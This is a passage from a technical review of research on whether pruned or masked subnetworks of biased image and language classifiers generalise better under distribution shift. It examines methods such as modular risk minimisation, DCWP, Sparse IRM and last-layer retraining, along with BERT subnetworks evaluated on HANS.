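The oracle subnetwork did far better than the full network on randomly coloured digits, and the two performed about equally well on data like the training data. The improvement might have come simply from using a smaller network. Sagawa and colleagues had argued in 2020 that a network with too few parameters to memorise its training data is less prone to overfit to spurious features. The researchers therefore tested two kinds of random subnetwork. One kept the same fraction of weights overall as the oracle, and the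 other kept the same fraction in each layer. Neither reached 60% accuracy, barely better than the full network, and the oracle did considerably better than random subnetworks at every level of sparsity they tried.

These controls rule out sparsity as the explanation, but the comparison with the full network is still unfair, as Zhang and colleagues concede, because the oracle had access to test-distribution data and the full network did not. The retraining uses only biased data, so any advantage from the test-distribution images must come through the mask. With one bit per weight, the mask can carry a lot of information about which weights respond to shape. The researchers say they use the oracle only to highlight the importance of structure.

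### Modular risk minimisation

A practical method has to find the mask without the test distribution. Zhang and colleagues propose modular risk minimisation (MRM), which works in three stages:

1. Record the network's initial weights $w_0$ and train all its weights on the training data for $N_1$ steps.
2. Freeze the trained weights and learn a mask on the same training data for $N_2$ steps, minimising the classification loss plus a penalty for keeping weights.
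3. Keep the weights that the finished mask selects. Reset them to their values in $w_0$, fix all the other weights at zero, and train the kept weights on the training data for $N_1$ steps.

MRM needs no information about which feature is spurious or which environment an image came from. The researchers say that a good structure should balance sparsity with how well it predicts from the invariant feature. However, the loss in stage 2 measures only how well the masked network predicts the label. It has no term that distinguishes shape from colour, so it can favour shape only if shape predicts the label better in the training data.

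On the coloured digits it does, and one can calculate by how much. Suppose 5% of the training digits have the colour of another class. The best possible classifier that sees only colour would give a probability of 0.95 to the class that goes with the colour and divide the rest among the other nine. Its average loss would be

$$-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{9}\approx 0.31.$$

A perfect shape classifier would have a loss of zero, so keeping the weights for shape can reduce the loss by up to 0.31 per image. The mask will keep them if they add less than that to the penalty. Colour then adds nothing to the accuracy, so dropping the weights for colour reduces the penalty without making the classifier less accurate. But if the penalty is too strong, the mask may keep the weights for colour and drop those for shape, because recognising ten colours probably takes fewer weights than recognising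 ten shapes. The researchers stress the importance of choosing a suitable level of sparsity.

The difference in loss comes entirely from the few bias-conflicting digits. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) later explicitly used such minority examples to search for a functional winning ticket in highly biased data.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the classification loss in MRM with three losses meant for data from several environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same final classifier works best in every environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in loss between environments, and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) reduces the loss in the environment where it is highest. Unlike MRM on its own, all three require each training image to be labelled with its environment.

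### Results on digits, coloured backgrounds and scenes

Besides the coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from photographs, inspired by Ahmed and colleagues. In ColoredObject, objects from ten classes appear on backgrounds of ten colours, with bias coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6 in training. In SceneObject, the backgrounds are photographs of ten kinds of scenery, and the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.7. Both test sets use random backgrounds.

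These are the test accuracies in per cent, with the reported deviations. "Full" is the full network trained with the loss named on the left, and "Sub" is the subnetwork found by MRM with the same loss. The last row is the full network trained with ERM on unbiased data, which the researchers treat as an upper bound.

| Loss | Digits, full | Digits, sub | Coloured backgrounds, full | Coloured backgrounds, sub | Scenes, full | Scenes, sub |
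|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.75 ± 1.84 | 72.98 ± 0.58 | 43.74 ± 2.11 | 54.85 ± 2.11 | 37.29 ± 2.74 | 39.44 ± 0.77 |
| IRM | 59.30 ± 1.88 | 70.86 ± 2.12 | 45.40 ± 2.40 | 52.35 ± 1.28 | 37.19 ± 2.58 | 39.14 ± 1.34 |
| REx | 75.61 ± 1.26 | 82.06 ± 0.73 | 47.20 ± 3.43 | 55.51 ± 2.76 | 38.84 ± 1.39 | 41.04 ± 1.46 |
| DRO | 78.25 ± 1.31 | 85.53 ± 0.61 | 51.95 ± 1.62 | 55.20 ± 1.40 | 36.34 ± 1.67 | 39.14 ± 1.60 |
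| ERM, unbiased data | 99.03 ± 0.08 | – | 72.37 ± 2.53 | – | 56.46 ± 0.75 | – |

The subnetwork has the higher average in all twelve comparisons. On digits, the gains are 15.23 points with ERM, 11.56 with IRM, 6.45 with REx and 7.28 with DRO. On coloured backgrounds, they are 11.11, 6.95, 8.31 and 3.25 points, in the same order. Most of these gains are much larger than the deviations, so the improvement on these two datasets looks real.

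The evidence is weak for scenes, the most realistic of the three datasets. The gains are between 1.95 and 2.80 points, and each is smaller than the sum of the two averages' deviations. With ERM and IRM, the gain is smaller than the full network's deviation alone. All four comparisons show a gain, but they share a dataset and a method, so they are not independent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the strong bias and note that the other methods also achieve little on this dataset. Even a network trained on unbiased data gets only 56.46%, so the task itself is also difficult.

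None of the subnetworks is close to unbiased. MRM closes about 37% of the gap between ERM on biased data and ERM on unbiased data for digits, about 39% for coloured backgrounds and 11% for scenes. "Less biased" would therefore be a more accurate description of these subnetworks than "unbiased".

Changing the loss can matter as much as changing the structure. On digits, DRO with the full network reaches 78.25%, about five points more than MRM, and REx also beats MRM. On coloured backgrounds, MRM beats all three of the other losses applied to the full network. Combining DRO with a mask gives the best result on digits, but on coloured backgrounds it barely improves on a mask with ERM (55.20% against 54.85%). This suggests that the two methods partly correct the same errors. The best reason to prefer MRM is that it needs no environment labels, which are often unavailable.

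### Does the structure do the work?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer to the question in their title is yes. They argue that MRM sets the "spurious part" of the weights to zero, and that random sparse networks of the same size can't achieve this. In the linear example, structure really is all that matters, because once the mask has removed the 25 spurious weights, training produces a classifier that uses the invariant feature whatever value the remaining weight starts from.

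In one of their own experiments with deep networks, however, the researchers kept the oracle and MRM masks but gave the weights new random values before retraining. Both subnetworks then lost their advantage, doing only about as well on randomly coloured digits as the full network trained with ERM. A particular arrangement of connections is therefore not enough to prevent a network from learning colour.

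One could reply that this interprets the word "structure" too strictly. The neurons in a layer are interchangeable until they receive their random weights, so no neuron is suited to detecting shape before then, and a mask can only pick out promising neurons in combination with their initial weights. This defence is reasonable and agrees with Frankle and Carbin's finding that winning tickets depend on their initial weights, but it changes the conclusion. The benefit comes from a selection of initial weights, and that selection was learned by training the network and then the mask.

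Such a selection may already contain part of the solution. Zhou and colleagues applied masks from trained networks to the untrained versions, which became far more accurate with no further training. The masks that Zhang and colleagues applied to the initial weights might similarly give the subnetwork a head start in recognising shape. It would then rely less on colour because it already had another way to reduce the loss. New random values would remove this head start, which is consistent with the loss of the advantage in the experiment when the weights were given new random values.

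Measuring the masked network's accuracy on randomly coloured digits before retraining would test this. If it is already well above 10%, the next step would be to start retraining the full network from a similar accuracy and see whether removing weights still helps.

Zhang and colleagues report that the subnetworks found by MRM and the oracle reach very similar accuracy, although the oracle's mask is learned from randomly coloured digits and MRM's from heavily biased ones. This is good news for MRM as a practical method, but it raises a related doubt. If the benefit depends on separating shape from colour precisely, access to unbiased images should have helped more than it did. The biased data may have been informative enough to find nearly the same weights. Alternatively, many masks learned from trained weights might help, simply because they select initial weights that are easy to train.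 An ordinary winning ticket, found by removing the smallest weights, would be a useful control because it isn't designed to exclude a spurious feature.

A second experiment is more favourable to the researchers' interpretation. They changed which colour went with which digit before retraining the subnetworks, and MRM's accuracy dropped only slightly, so the mask had not just stored facts such as "red means three". In their slides, Zhang and colleagues go further, describing the learned structure as invariant to any kind of spurious colour relationship. The experiment supports this for other pairings of colours and digits, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of other spurious features, such as texture or position. Accuracy would also have held up if the mask had only given the subnetwork a head start in recognising shape.

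### Better training or less bias?

MRM also raises accuracy on the training distribution in all twelve comparisons that Zhang and colleagues report. With ERM, accuracy rises from 98.10% for the full network to 98.90% for the subnetwork on digits, from 87.56% to 94.01% on coloured backgrounds, and from 98.87% to 99.61% on scenes. If a mask worked only by removing a spurious feature that is useful in training, one would expect training accuracy to stay the same or fall.

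An increase of 0.80 points on digits looks trivial next to a gain of 15.23 points in the test, but the two may be the same improvement. If the training environments are equally large, the average bias coefficient is 0.95 in training and 0 in the test. Digits with a conflicting colour are then 20 times as common in the test data. Suppose the subnetwork differs from the full network only in that it gets more of these digits right, and does so equally often in both datasets. Its gain in the test should be 20 times its gain in training:

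| Loss | Gain in training accuracy | Gain predicted in the test | Gain observed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.80 | 16.0 | 15.23 |
| IRM | 0.59 | 11.8 | 11.56 |
| REx | 0.42 | 8.4 | 6.45 |
| DRO | 0.43 | 8.6 | 7.28 |

The prediction is close for ERM and IRM and somewhat too high for the other two. So the subnetworks probably recognise shape better than the full networks, as Zhang and colleagues say. But on this dataset the improvement isn't specific to unfamiliar data. The full network misclassifies some of the bias-conflicting digits in its training distribution, and the subnetwork misclassifies fewer of them. The test set consists almost entirely of such digits.

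Any other change that helps a network learn these few digits should therefore have a similar effect. Longer training is an obvious candidate. The subnetwork's final training takes as many steps as the full network's, but producing its mask takes another $N_1 + N_2$ steps. Training the full network for the same total number of steps would help to separate the effect of the mask from that of the extra training.

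The same calculation fails on the photographs, where memorisation interferes. On coloured backgrounds, the average coefficient in training is 0.7, so conflicting images are only about 3.3 times as common in the test. The training gain of 6.45 points would therefore predict a test gain of about 21 points, almost twice the observed gain. Even without any bias, a network scores 95.00% in training and 72.37% in the test on this dataset, so much of its training accuracy doesn't carry over to new photographs. Some of the subnetwork's better training score is presumably memorisation too. On scenes, the full network fits 98.87% of the training data but gets only 37.29% of the test images right, so it has few training errors left to help it learn more about the objects.

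### Labels without noise

MRM depends on the invariant feature determining the label perfectly, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately chose data with this property. In the two-class version of the coloured digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues made 25% of the labels wrong, so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. Whether a model should still learn shape in that case is controversial. Without label noise, it clearly should, and Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason why MRM can work although nothing in it enforces invariance between environments.

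With label noise, the same procedure could select the wrong weights. Suppose shape agrees with a two-class label 75% of the time and colour agrees with it 85% of the time. The best classifier that uses only shape has an average loss of about 0.56, compared with about 0.42 for the best one that uses only colour. A mask with room for only one feature would therefore keep colour. Using both would reduce the loss further, but the subnetwork would still depend on colour.

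Real photographs probably fall in between. A cow's shape determines its label in principle, but the animal may be half hidden, far away or wrongly labelled, and the pasture may then be the better clue.

The opposite extreme is a spurious feature that always predicts the label correctly in training, so the data contain no bias-conflicting examples. Using colour then gives the same loss as using shape, and only the penalty determines which weights the mask keeps. When *Agree to Disagree* (2022) ran MRM on such a dataset, the subnetworks were no better than random at recognising the feature that mattered.

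## Later tests of the claim in image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues obtained their largest gains on a set of digits in which about one in twenty had a misleading colour. Other groups have since tried masks on data with far fewer of these bias-conflicting examples and on photographs of faces. They have also proposed other reasons why removing some of a biased classifier's weights might improve it.

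### When bias-conflicting examples are rare

In *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, Park and colleagues object that the evidence for unbiased subnetworks came mainly from masks trained on unbiased images, which are often unavailable. In *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection to MRM and add that its pruning doesn't target any particular feature. The objection about data applies to the oracle subnetwork but not to MRM, which learns its mask from the training data alone. The criticism about targeting is fair, because MRM's loss doesn't distinguish shape from colour.

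Park and colleagues analyse Zhang and colleagues' linear example, in which each of *D* spurious features equals the label with probability *p*. They take a classifier after a limited amount of training and apply a random mask. The mask keeps the invariant weight with probability $\pi_{\text{inv}}$ and the *i*-th spurious weight with probability $\pi_i$. If $\alpha_i$ is the size of that spurious weight relative to the invariant one, the classifier's error rate is at most

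$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\left(\pi_{\text{inv}}+(2p-1)\sum_i\alpha_i\pi_i\right)^2}{1+4\sum_i\alpha_i^2}\right).$$

In biased data, *p* is above 1/2, so keeping more spurious weights lowers the bound. After the shift, *p* is 1/2 and the spurious term disappears. Mask training on biased data therefore favours keeping weights that are useless after the shift.

Suppose there are 25 spurious features with *p* = 0.9, each with 0.36 times the weight of the invariant feature, and the mask keeps everything. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 0.00013 in training and 1.73 after the shift. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the second bound is uninformative. The gap suggests that the errors differ but doesn't prove it, because both figures are only upper bounds. The bound after the shift also doesn't depend on the chance of keeping spurious weights, although removing them would reduce the real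 error.

Longer training helps in principle, but only slowly. Park and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and an exponential loss, each spurious weight settles at ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) while the invariant weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. In the example, the spurious weights settle at about 1.1. The paper's formulas imply that the invariant weight would take about 20 billion units of training time to become ten times as large as each spurious weight (one unit is one step at a learning rate of 1). Even then, the classifier would misclassify 2.2% of examples after the shift.

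Bias-conflicting examples are a faster remedy. Suppose each spurious feature takes the wrong value with an extra probability $\phi$ and otherwise behaves as before. The factor 2*p* − 1 in the bound becomes 2*p*(1 − $\phi$) − 1, which is zero when

$$\phi = 1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

For *p* = 0.9, this is about 44%. The spurious features are then right half the time, so keeping their weights does not help mask training.

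### Training the mask on the rare examples

This analysis led Park and colleagues to a method called Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), which looks for bias-conflicting images without knowing what the bias is. It first trains a separate network to be as biased as possible. This network's loss multiplies each image's usual gradient by $p_y^{0.7}$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. An image with a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with a probability of 0.1 keeps only 20%, so training concentrates on the easy images. If this network gets a training image wrong, DCWP treats the image as bias-conflicting.

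DCWP then trains the main network in the ordinary way and freezes its weights. It learns a mask with the same kind of sampling as MRM, but shows the suspected bias-conflicting images far more often. It also adds an alignment loss, which encourages the network to represent images of the same class similarly whether or not they conflict with the bias. Finally, it fine-tunes the kept weights from their trained values, whereas MRM would reset them.

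The tests used coloured digits, CIFAR-10 photographs with a characteristic type of damage for most images of each class (such as blur or noise), and photographs of faces. The faces task was to tell younger people from older ones, but nearly all the younger people in the training data were women and nearly all the older ones were men. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over four runs:

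| Dataset | Share of bias-conflicting images | Full network, ERM | MRM | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 62.36 | 60.98 | 93.41 |
| Coloured digits | 1% | 81.73 | 80.42 | 95.98 |
| Coloured digits | 2% | 89.33 | 89.31 | 97.16 |
| Coloured digits | 5% | 95.22 | 95.23 | 98.02 |
| Damaged photographs | 0.5% | 22.02 | 23.92 | 35.90 |
| Damaged photographs | 1% | 28.00 | 27.77 | 41.56 |
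| Damaged photographs | 2% | 34.63 | 33.53 | 49.01 |
| Damaged photographs | 5% | 45.66 | 47.00 | 56.17 |
| Faces | 0.5% | 52.25 | 54.75 | 60.35 |

The figures for faces cover only bias-conflicting test images, where guessing would give 50%.

MRM does little better than ordinary training in any row and slightly worse in several, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported a 15-point gain on digits. However, Park and colleagues wrote their own version of MRM and don't show that it reproduces the original gain on the original data.

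The full networks' accuracy was also very different. With 5% of digits conflicting, close to the share in Zhang and colleagues' data, the full network already gets 95.22% right, so MRM has little left to correct. In the original experiment, the full network got 57.75%. The datasets aren't identical, but training probably accounts for some of this difference. In a separate experiment with 1% conflicting digits, Park and colleagues deliberately used an optimiser that gave a weaker baseline, and the full network's accuracy was 43.10% instead of 81.73%. So different training can make a full network rely much less on colour, even without a mask. I think this makes it more likely that some of MRM's original gain came from better training.

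The fairest test of MRM is therefore the top row, and MRM fails it. In that row, the full network starts at 62.36% and only 249 of 55,000 training digits conflict.

### How much does the mask contribute?

DCWP changes the loss and the training examples as well as the structure of the network. Park and colleagues separated these effects in the experiment with the weaker baseline:

| Treatment of bias-conflicting digits | Without a mask | With a mask |
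|---|---|---|
| None in the final training | 43.10% | 50.29% |
| Shown more often | 73.20% | 84.79% |
| Shown more often, with the alignment loss | 79.28% | 87.96% |

Showing the network the conflicting digits more often adds 30 points without a mask. The mask adds 7 to 12 points in each row, and even in the first row, mask training used the extra conflicting digits. So the mask helps, but most of the improvement comes from giving the network better evidence that colour is unreliable.

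Results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, follow the same pattern. The task is to recognise blonde hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Ordinary training reached 47.02% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair and gender. The extra training signals raised this to 67.85%, and the mask raised it to 79.30%, while average accuracy fell from 97.80% to 94.50%. Another method without a mask reached 76.80% on the worst group.

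Sparsity alone didn't help. On damaged photographs with 5% conflicting images, accuracy fell from 45.66% to 44.21% when Park and colleagues removed 90% of the weights with a standard pruning method. The result depends on which weights are removed and which images guide that choice. On faces, the biased network flagged only about 30 of the 96 conflicting images, and most of the images it flagged were not conflicting, which probably helps explain the modest result of 60.35%.

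Two further results bear on whether the trained network already contained the unbiased part. Resetting the kept weights to their initial values limited the gain, although a mask trained with the new loss still helped after a reset. This supports the idea that the trained weights contain something useful, but gives less support to the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns initial weights. Park and colleagues also plotted the network's internal representations of randomly coloured digits. Images clustered by colour before masking and by digit afterwards, even though the remaining weights hadn't changed. But the alignment loss directly rewards clustering by digit, so the plot can't show whether this structure was already in the network or was created by masking.

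### Enforcing sparsity from the start

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that MRM trains the full network before removing any weights. If the network learns little about shape during that training, the mask may remove weights that could have been trained to detect it, and the final training can't restore them.

Their argument concerns invariant risk minimisation (IRM), one of the losses that Zhang and colleagues combined with MRM. A linear model with more features than training examples can usually fit every example exactly. Suppose there are 100 examples, a few invariant features and 120 spurious or random ones. The model can then fit all 100 labels using only the spurious and random features. Its loss is zero in every environment, and so is IRM's penalty, which measures how far the classifier is from its best setting in each environment. A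 classifier that uses only the invariant features can't have a lower loss, and with noisy labels its loss is higher. Adding more varied environments doesn't help as long as the features outnumber the examples.

Experiments with coloured digits were consistent with this. As Zhou, Lin and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 64 to 640 units, test accuracy rose steadily with ordinary training but fell with IRM once the width exceeded 160 units.

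Their solution, Sparse IRM, trains the weights and the mask together and limits the size of the mask throughout:

$$\min_{w,m}\; L(w,m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i\le K.$$

Here *L* is the IRM objective for the masked network. A small enough budget *K* is meant to leave too little room for all the spurious and random features, so that training keeps the invariant ones. The researchers compared the method with IRM and MRM on coloured digits, using two dataset sizes, several layer widths and two types of penalty between environments. They report gaps of up to 40% in its favour, though a typical gap may be much smaller.

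The argument about the budget assumes that bad features greatly outnumber invariant ones. That's plausible for random noise, but a tight budget alone could favour colour over shape, as too strong a penalty could in MRM. Sparse IRM also uses environment labels to penalise reliance on colour when its relation to the digit varies. The original proof may also contain an error, since *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, a later paper on the same method, calls its own analysis of the method's effectiveness with limited data the "first correct" one.

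DCWP weakens the objection to pruning after training, because it also starts from a fully trained network and improves accuracy considerably. When pruning happens may matter less than whether the mask's training data contain enough counterexamples.

Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, also train a mask and the weights together, but try to encourage specialisation and reuse directly. If $\pi_{pi}$ is the mask value for the *i*-th connection leaving neuron *p*, they add weighted versions of two penalties to the loss:

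$$S_1=\sum_p\Big(\sum_i\pi_{pi}\Big)^2,\qquad S_2=\sum_p\sqrt{\sum_i\pi_{pi}^2}.$$

$S_1$ discourages any neuron from having many outgoing connections, and $S_2$ encourages the network to drop some neurons altogether. Suppose two neurons have four outgoing connections in total, each with a value of 1. Splitting them evenly gives $S_1$ = 8 and $S_2$ = 2.83, while giving all four to one neuron gives $S_1$ = 16 and $S_2$ = 2. The two penalties therefore favour opposite arrangements, and the result depends on their relative strength.

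The test data reversed the training correlation between colour and label. The penalties and mask raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.23% to 38.20% with ordinary training and from 67.69% to 71.88% with IRM. Gains were similar for a perceptron and below one point on rotated digits. Ashok and colleagues call these results preliminary. They don't report standard deviations or compare their method with MRM. Neither penalty measures whether a feature is useful in more than one environment. IRM alone added more than 32 points, so changing the training objective had a much larger effect than the mask, as with DCWP.

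### Invariant features without a separate subnetwork

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, correct a biased classifier more simply. They retrain only its last layer, using balanced data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. This recovers much of the lost robustness, so the earlier layers must already have represented the invariant features, and the last layer was giving them too little weight.

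Those features don't need to have their own weights. Suppose a number *s* represents shape and *c* represents colour, but the last layer receives only the mixtures *s* + *c* and *s* − *c*. If its weights are 2 and −1, the classifier computes

$$2(s+c)-(s-c)=s+3c,$$

so colour has three times as much influence as shape. Removing the second weight leaves 2*s* + 2*c*, and removing the first leaves *c* − *s*. No mask on this layer gives a classifier that depends on shape alone. Retraining can change both weights to 1, and the output becomes 2*s*. A mask on the earlier layers might still separate shape from colour, but only if different weights carry them there.

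Last-layer retraining doesn't rule out a shape subnetwork, though. It would work just as well if shape and colour had entirely separate neurons, because the new last layer could ignore the colour neurons. But its success means a biased classifier can be easy to correct without being modular, so the success of a mask isn't enough to establish a functional module.

The most useful comparison would be between a mask and a new last layer trained on the same balanced images. Researchers could then remove the supposed shape subnetwork and retrain the last layer. If the network could still recognise shape, the mask would have missed some of the weights that represent it. Park and colleagues' results without a mask come close to this comparison, but they fine-tuned the whole network, so those results don't show how much retraining the last layer alone could have achieved.

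### When sparse hypotheses generalise

Much of this work assumes that a sparser solution should generalise better. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a version of this idea for rules that depend on few features of the input.

Suppose each input has *n* features and the true rule *f* depends on at most *k* of them. A learner considers only rules that also depend on at most *k* features. Let *d* be the VC dimension of these rules on any fixed choice of *k* features, which is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. The theorem requires at least

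$$m = C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

training examples, where *C* is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule *h* in this class that fits all the examples then has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on the test data, provided that the features used by *f* or *h* have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change in any way.

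The proof relies on the fact that whether *h* and *f* disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same distribution in the test as in training, *h* and *f* disagree equally often in both, so a standard result that limits their disagreement in training also limits it in the test.

The condition has to cover the features in *h* as well as those in *f*. Aaronson and colleagues imagine training a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs that all have a red pixel in the top-left corner. A rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the wrong answer otherwise fits the training data perfectly. If the pixel is yellow in every test photograph, the rule is always wrong. A sparser rule avoids this by not using the pixel.

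Sparsity can't be used to make the same choice between shape and colour when colour always matches the label in training, because both rules fit the data and, if each counts as one feature, are equally sparse. For the colour rule, the theorem guarantees success only where the joint distribution of shape and colour stays the same, and the coloured-digit test changes that distribution. Bias-conflicting examples, in which the colour is misleading, favour the shape rule because the colour rule doesn't fit them. If 5% of training digits have a misleading colour, a colour rule has a 0.6% chance of fitting all of 100 random examples.

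A more general version of the theorem allows the relevant features to change. It requires that anything reasonably common in the test is at least *r* times as common in training, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/*r*. With ten equally common digits and random test colours, 90% of test digits have a misleading colour. If 5% of training digits have one and the misleading colours are evenly spread, *r* is 0.05/0.9, or about 1/18. If 0.5% do, *r* is about 1/180, so about ten times as many examples are needed. This is only an illustration, because the theorem covers two-way labels and the digits have ten classes, but it is consistent with Park and colleagues' explanation of why rare counterexamples make the problem so hard.

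The theorem assumes that the world comes already divided into features, such as what one sees and what one hears. Aaronson and colleagues explain why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until 2030 and green afterwards. All the emeralds anyone has seen are both green and grue. "Emeralds are green" looks simpler because it doesn't mention time, but someone whose basic concepts were grue and bleen would have to mention 2030 to define green. Sparsity therefore favours the right rule only if one starts with the right features.

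Pixels are poor candidates for the features of an image, although they are the obvious choice. Recognising a digit's shape takes many pixels, while a few reveal its colour, so the biased rule, which uses colour, is the sparser one. Aaronson and colleagues also prove their result for rules that depend on a few directions in the input, each of which can combine many features. This makes the result less dependent on a particular set of features. The distribution must then match along the directions that *f* and *h* use. This version also needs more training examples, since the bound for a broad class of such rules grows in proportion to *n* rather than to its logarithm.

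Sparsity in weights, which MRM encourages, is also different from sparsity in features. A single neuron connected to all 784 pixels of a digit image has only 784 weights but depends on 784 features. A network with two input pixels and two layers of 1,000 neurons has over a million weights but depends on only two features. A network with a sparse mask is therefore a sparse rule in the theorem's sense only if its remaining weights leave most of the inputs unused.

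Aaronson and colleagues tested feature sparsity on census data, using a linear classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained it on Californians and tested it on Texans. With 702 of 711 input columns in use, average accuracy over the two classes was 87.63% on Californians held out of training and 77.29% on Texans. A stronger sparsity penalty left about 102 columns and raised accuracy on Texans to 86.81%, while accuracy on Californians hardly changed, at 87.54%. Cutting further, to eight columns, lowered accuracy on Texans to 81.72%.

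The shift is realistic and the benefit is large. However, the researchers set categories that occurred only in California to zero in the Texan data, which may have made the denser models fail more badly. They call the result an association and don't claim to have verified the theorem's condition, because they compared the columns one at a time and didn't know which features determine income.

### Predicting accuracy from a network's inner workings

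Even if no subnetwork is unbiased, how a network connects its parts might indicate how well it will perform on unfamiliar images. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in vision transformers, which apply the Transformer architecture to images. It aims to choose the best model for new data before deployment and to detect a loss of accuracy afterwards, in both cases without labels for the new images. Common substitutes for labels, such as the model's confidence, are often unreliable because they depend only on the model's outputs.

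*Inside-Out* derives measures from the model's internal circuits. Its supplement lists several natural shifts used in the tests before deployment: tissue images from different hospitals, photographs from motion-triggered cameras at different locations, and pictures in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Inside-Out* (2026), the new measures improved on existing ones in their correlation with actual performance, by an average of 13.4% for choosing a model and 34.1% for monitoring one.

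If these figures hold up, they link internal structure to out-of-distribution performance on much more realistic data than coloured digits. But a measure can predict accuracy without showing which part of the network is responsible for it. To show that a circuit explains the performance, researchers would have to change the circuit and observe the predicted change in accuracy.

Circuits may not be the best source of such predictions, either. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that methods based on detailed mechanisms are often poor at predicting failures in real use. It proposes measuring the whole system instead, much as doctors use biomarkers to estimate a patient's prognosis before they understand every step of the disease.

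## Subnetworks of one language model that generalise differently

Language models learn shortcuts too, and one of the best known is word overlap. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the second sentence usually follows from the first if it repeats many of its words, so a model can score well by looking for repeated words.

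HANS is a test set on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words, and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The actor ran". On pairs like these, a model that relied entirely on overlap would score 0%, while random guessing would score 50%. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, after ordinary training, got 84.6% of MNLI pairs right but only 9.5% of the HANS pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. The HANS score had a standard deviation of almost ten points across training runs, so some runs produced models that had learned much more than the shortcut.

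### Similar scores, different generalisation

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked inside a BERT model for subnetworks that had learned more than the shortcut. They fine-tuned the model on MNLI, froze it, and trained masks over its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention). They avoided masking single weights because that can produce subnetworks that behave completely differently from the full model.

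Each mask had to remove a set share of the components while reproducing the full model's predictions as closely as possible. The researchers replaced a removed component's output with its average and repeated the search with 12 random seeds. No mask removed an MLP layer, although every mask was allowed to.

With half the components removed, every subnetwork scored within about three points of the full model's 83.3% accuracy on MNLI, but the subnetworks' accuracy on the "if" sentences in HANS ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Their strengths also differed. One scored 41.4% on pairs with subject and object swapped and 18.0% on "if" sentences, while another scored 19.5% on the swapped pairs and 50.2% on "if" sentences. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI, but nearly all failed on almost every kind of misleading pair.

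Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that sparser subnetworks generalise worse. This is true overall but not for every kind of sentence. On "if" sentences, the full model scored only 33.0%, and the best subnetwork beat it by 17 points. On sentences with swapped subjects and objects, the full model scored 86.7%, more than twice the score of either of the two subnetworks above.

### Grokking and competing subnetworks

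One possible explanation is that the model contains several separate solutions to the task, which compete during training until one dominates. This idea comes from research on grokking, in which a network first fits its training data without generalising and then, after much more training, suddenly generalises.

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied grokking in a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Its input was a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply. It soon got all the training examples right, but its accuracy on new examples stayed at chance until much later, when it jumped to 100%.

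To see which neurons mattered, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions changed. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, they depended on only six neurons in three of the runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons would be enough to detect each combination of three values separately, and the researchers found a way to do it with six.

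Shortly before the jump, the weights of these few neurons grew rapidly, while most others shrank towards zero. The small group then determined the network's predictions, which the rest of the network could no longer reproduce. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork and a largely separate sparse one, but they claim it only for this setting. They also caution that the dense subnetwork may do more than memorise. In a related experiment on addition, a network trained on *a* + *b* could already give the right answer for *b* + *a* before the jump.

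*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives evidence of competition in another small-scale setting, where the number of different tasks in the training data was varied. With fewer than about 94 tasks, the network memorised them. With more, it developed an induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and uses what came next. Few networks ended up in between, which the paper attributes to a race between the two mechanisms.

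Different solutions can also coexist in one model. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) trained Transformers on sentences that fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. Subnetworks for both rules persisted throughout training, even when the full model mostly followed one rule. They existed because the data were ambiguous, and adding examples that fitted only the grammatical rule made some of them disappear.

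### A core that every subnetwork shares

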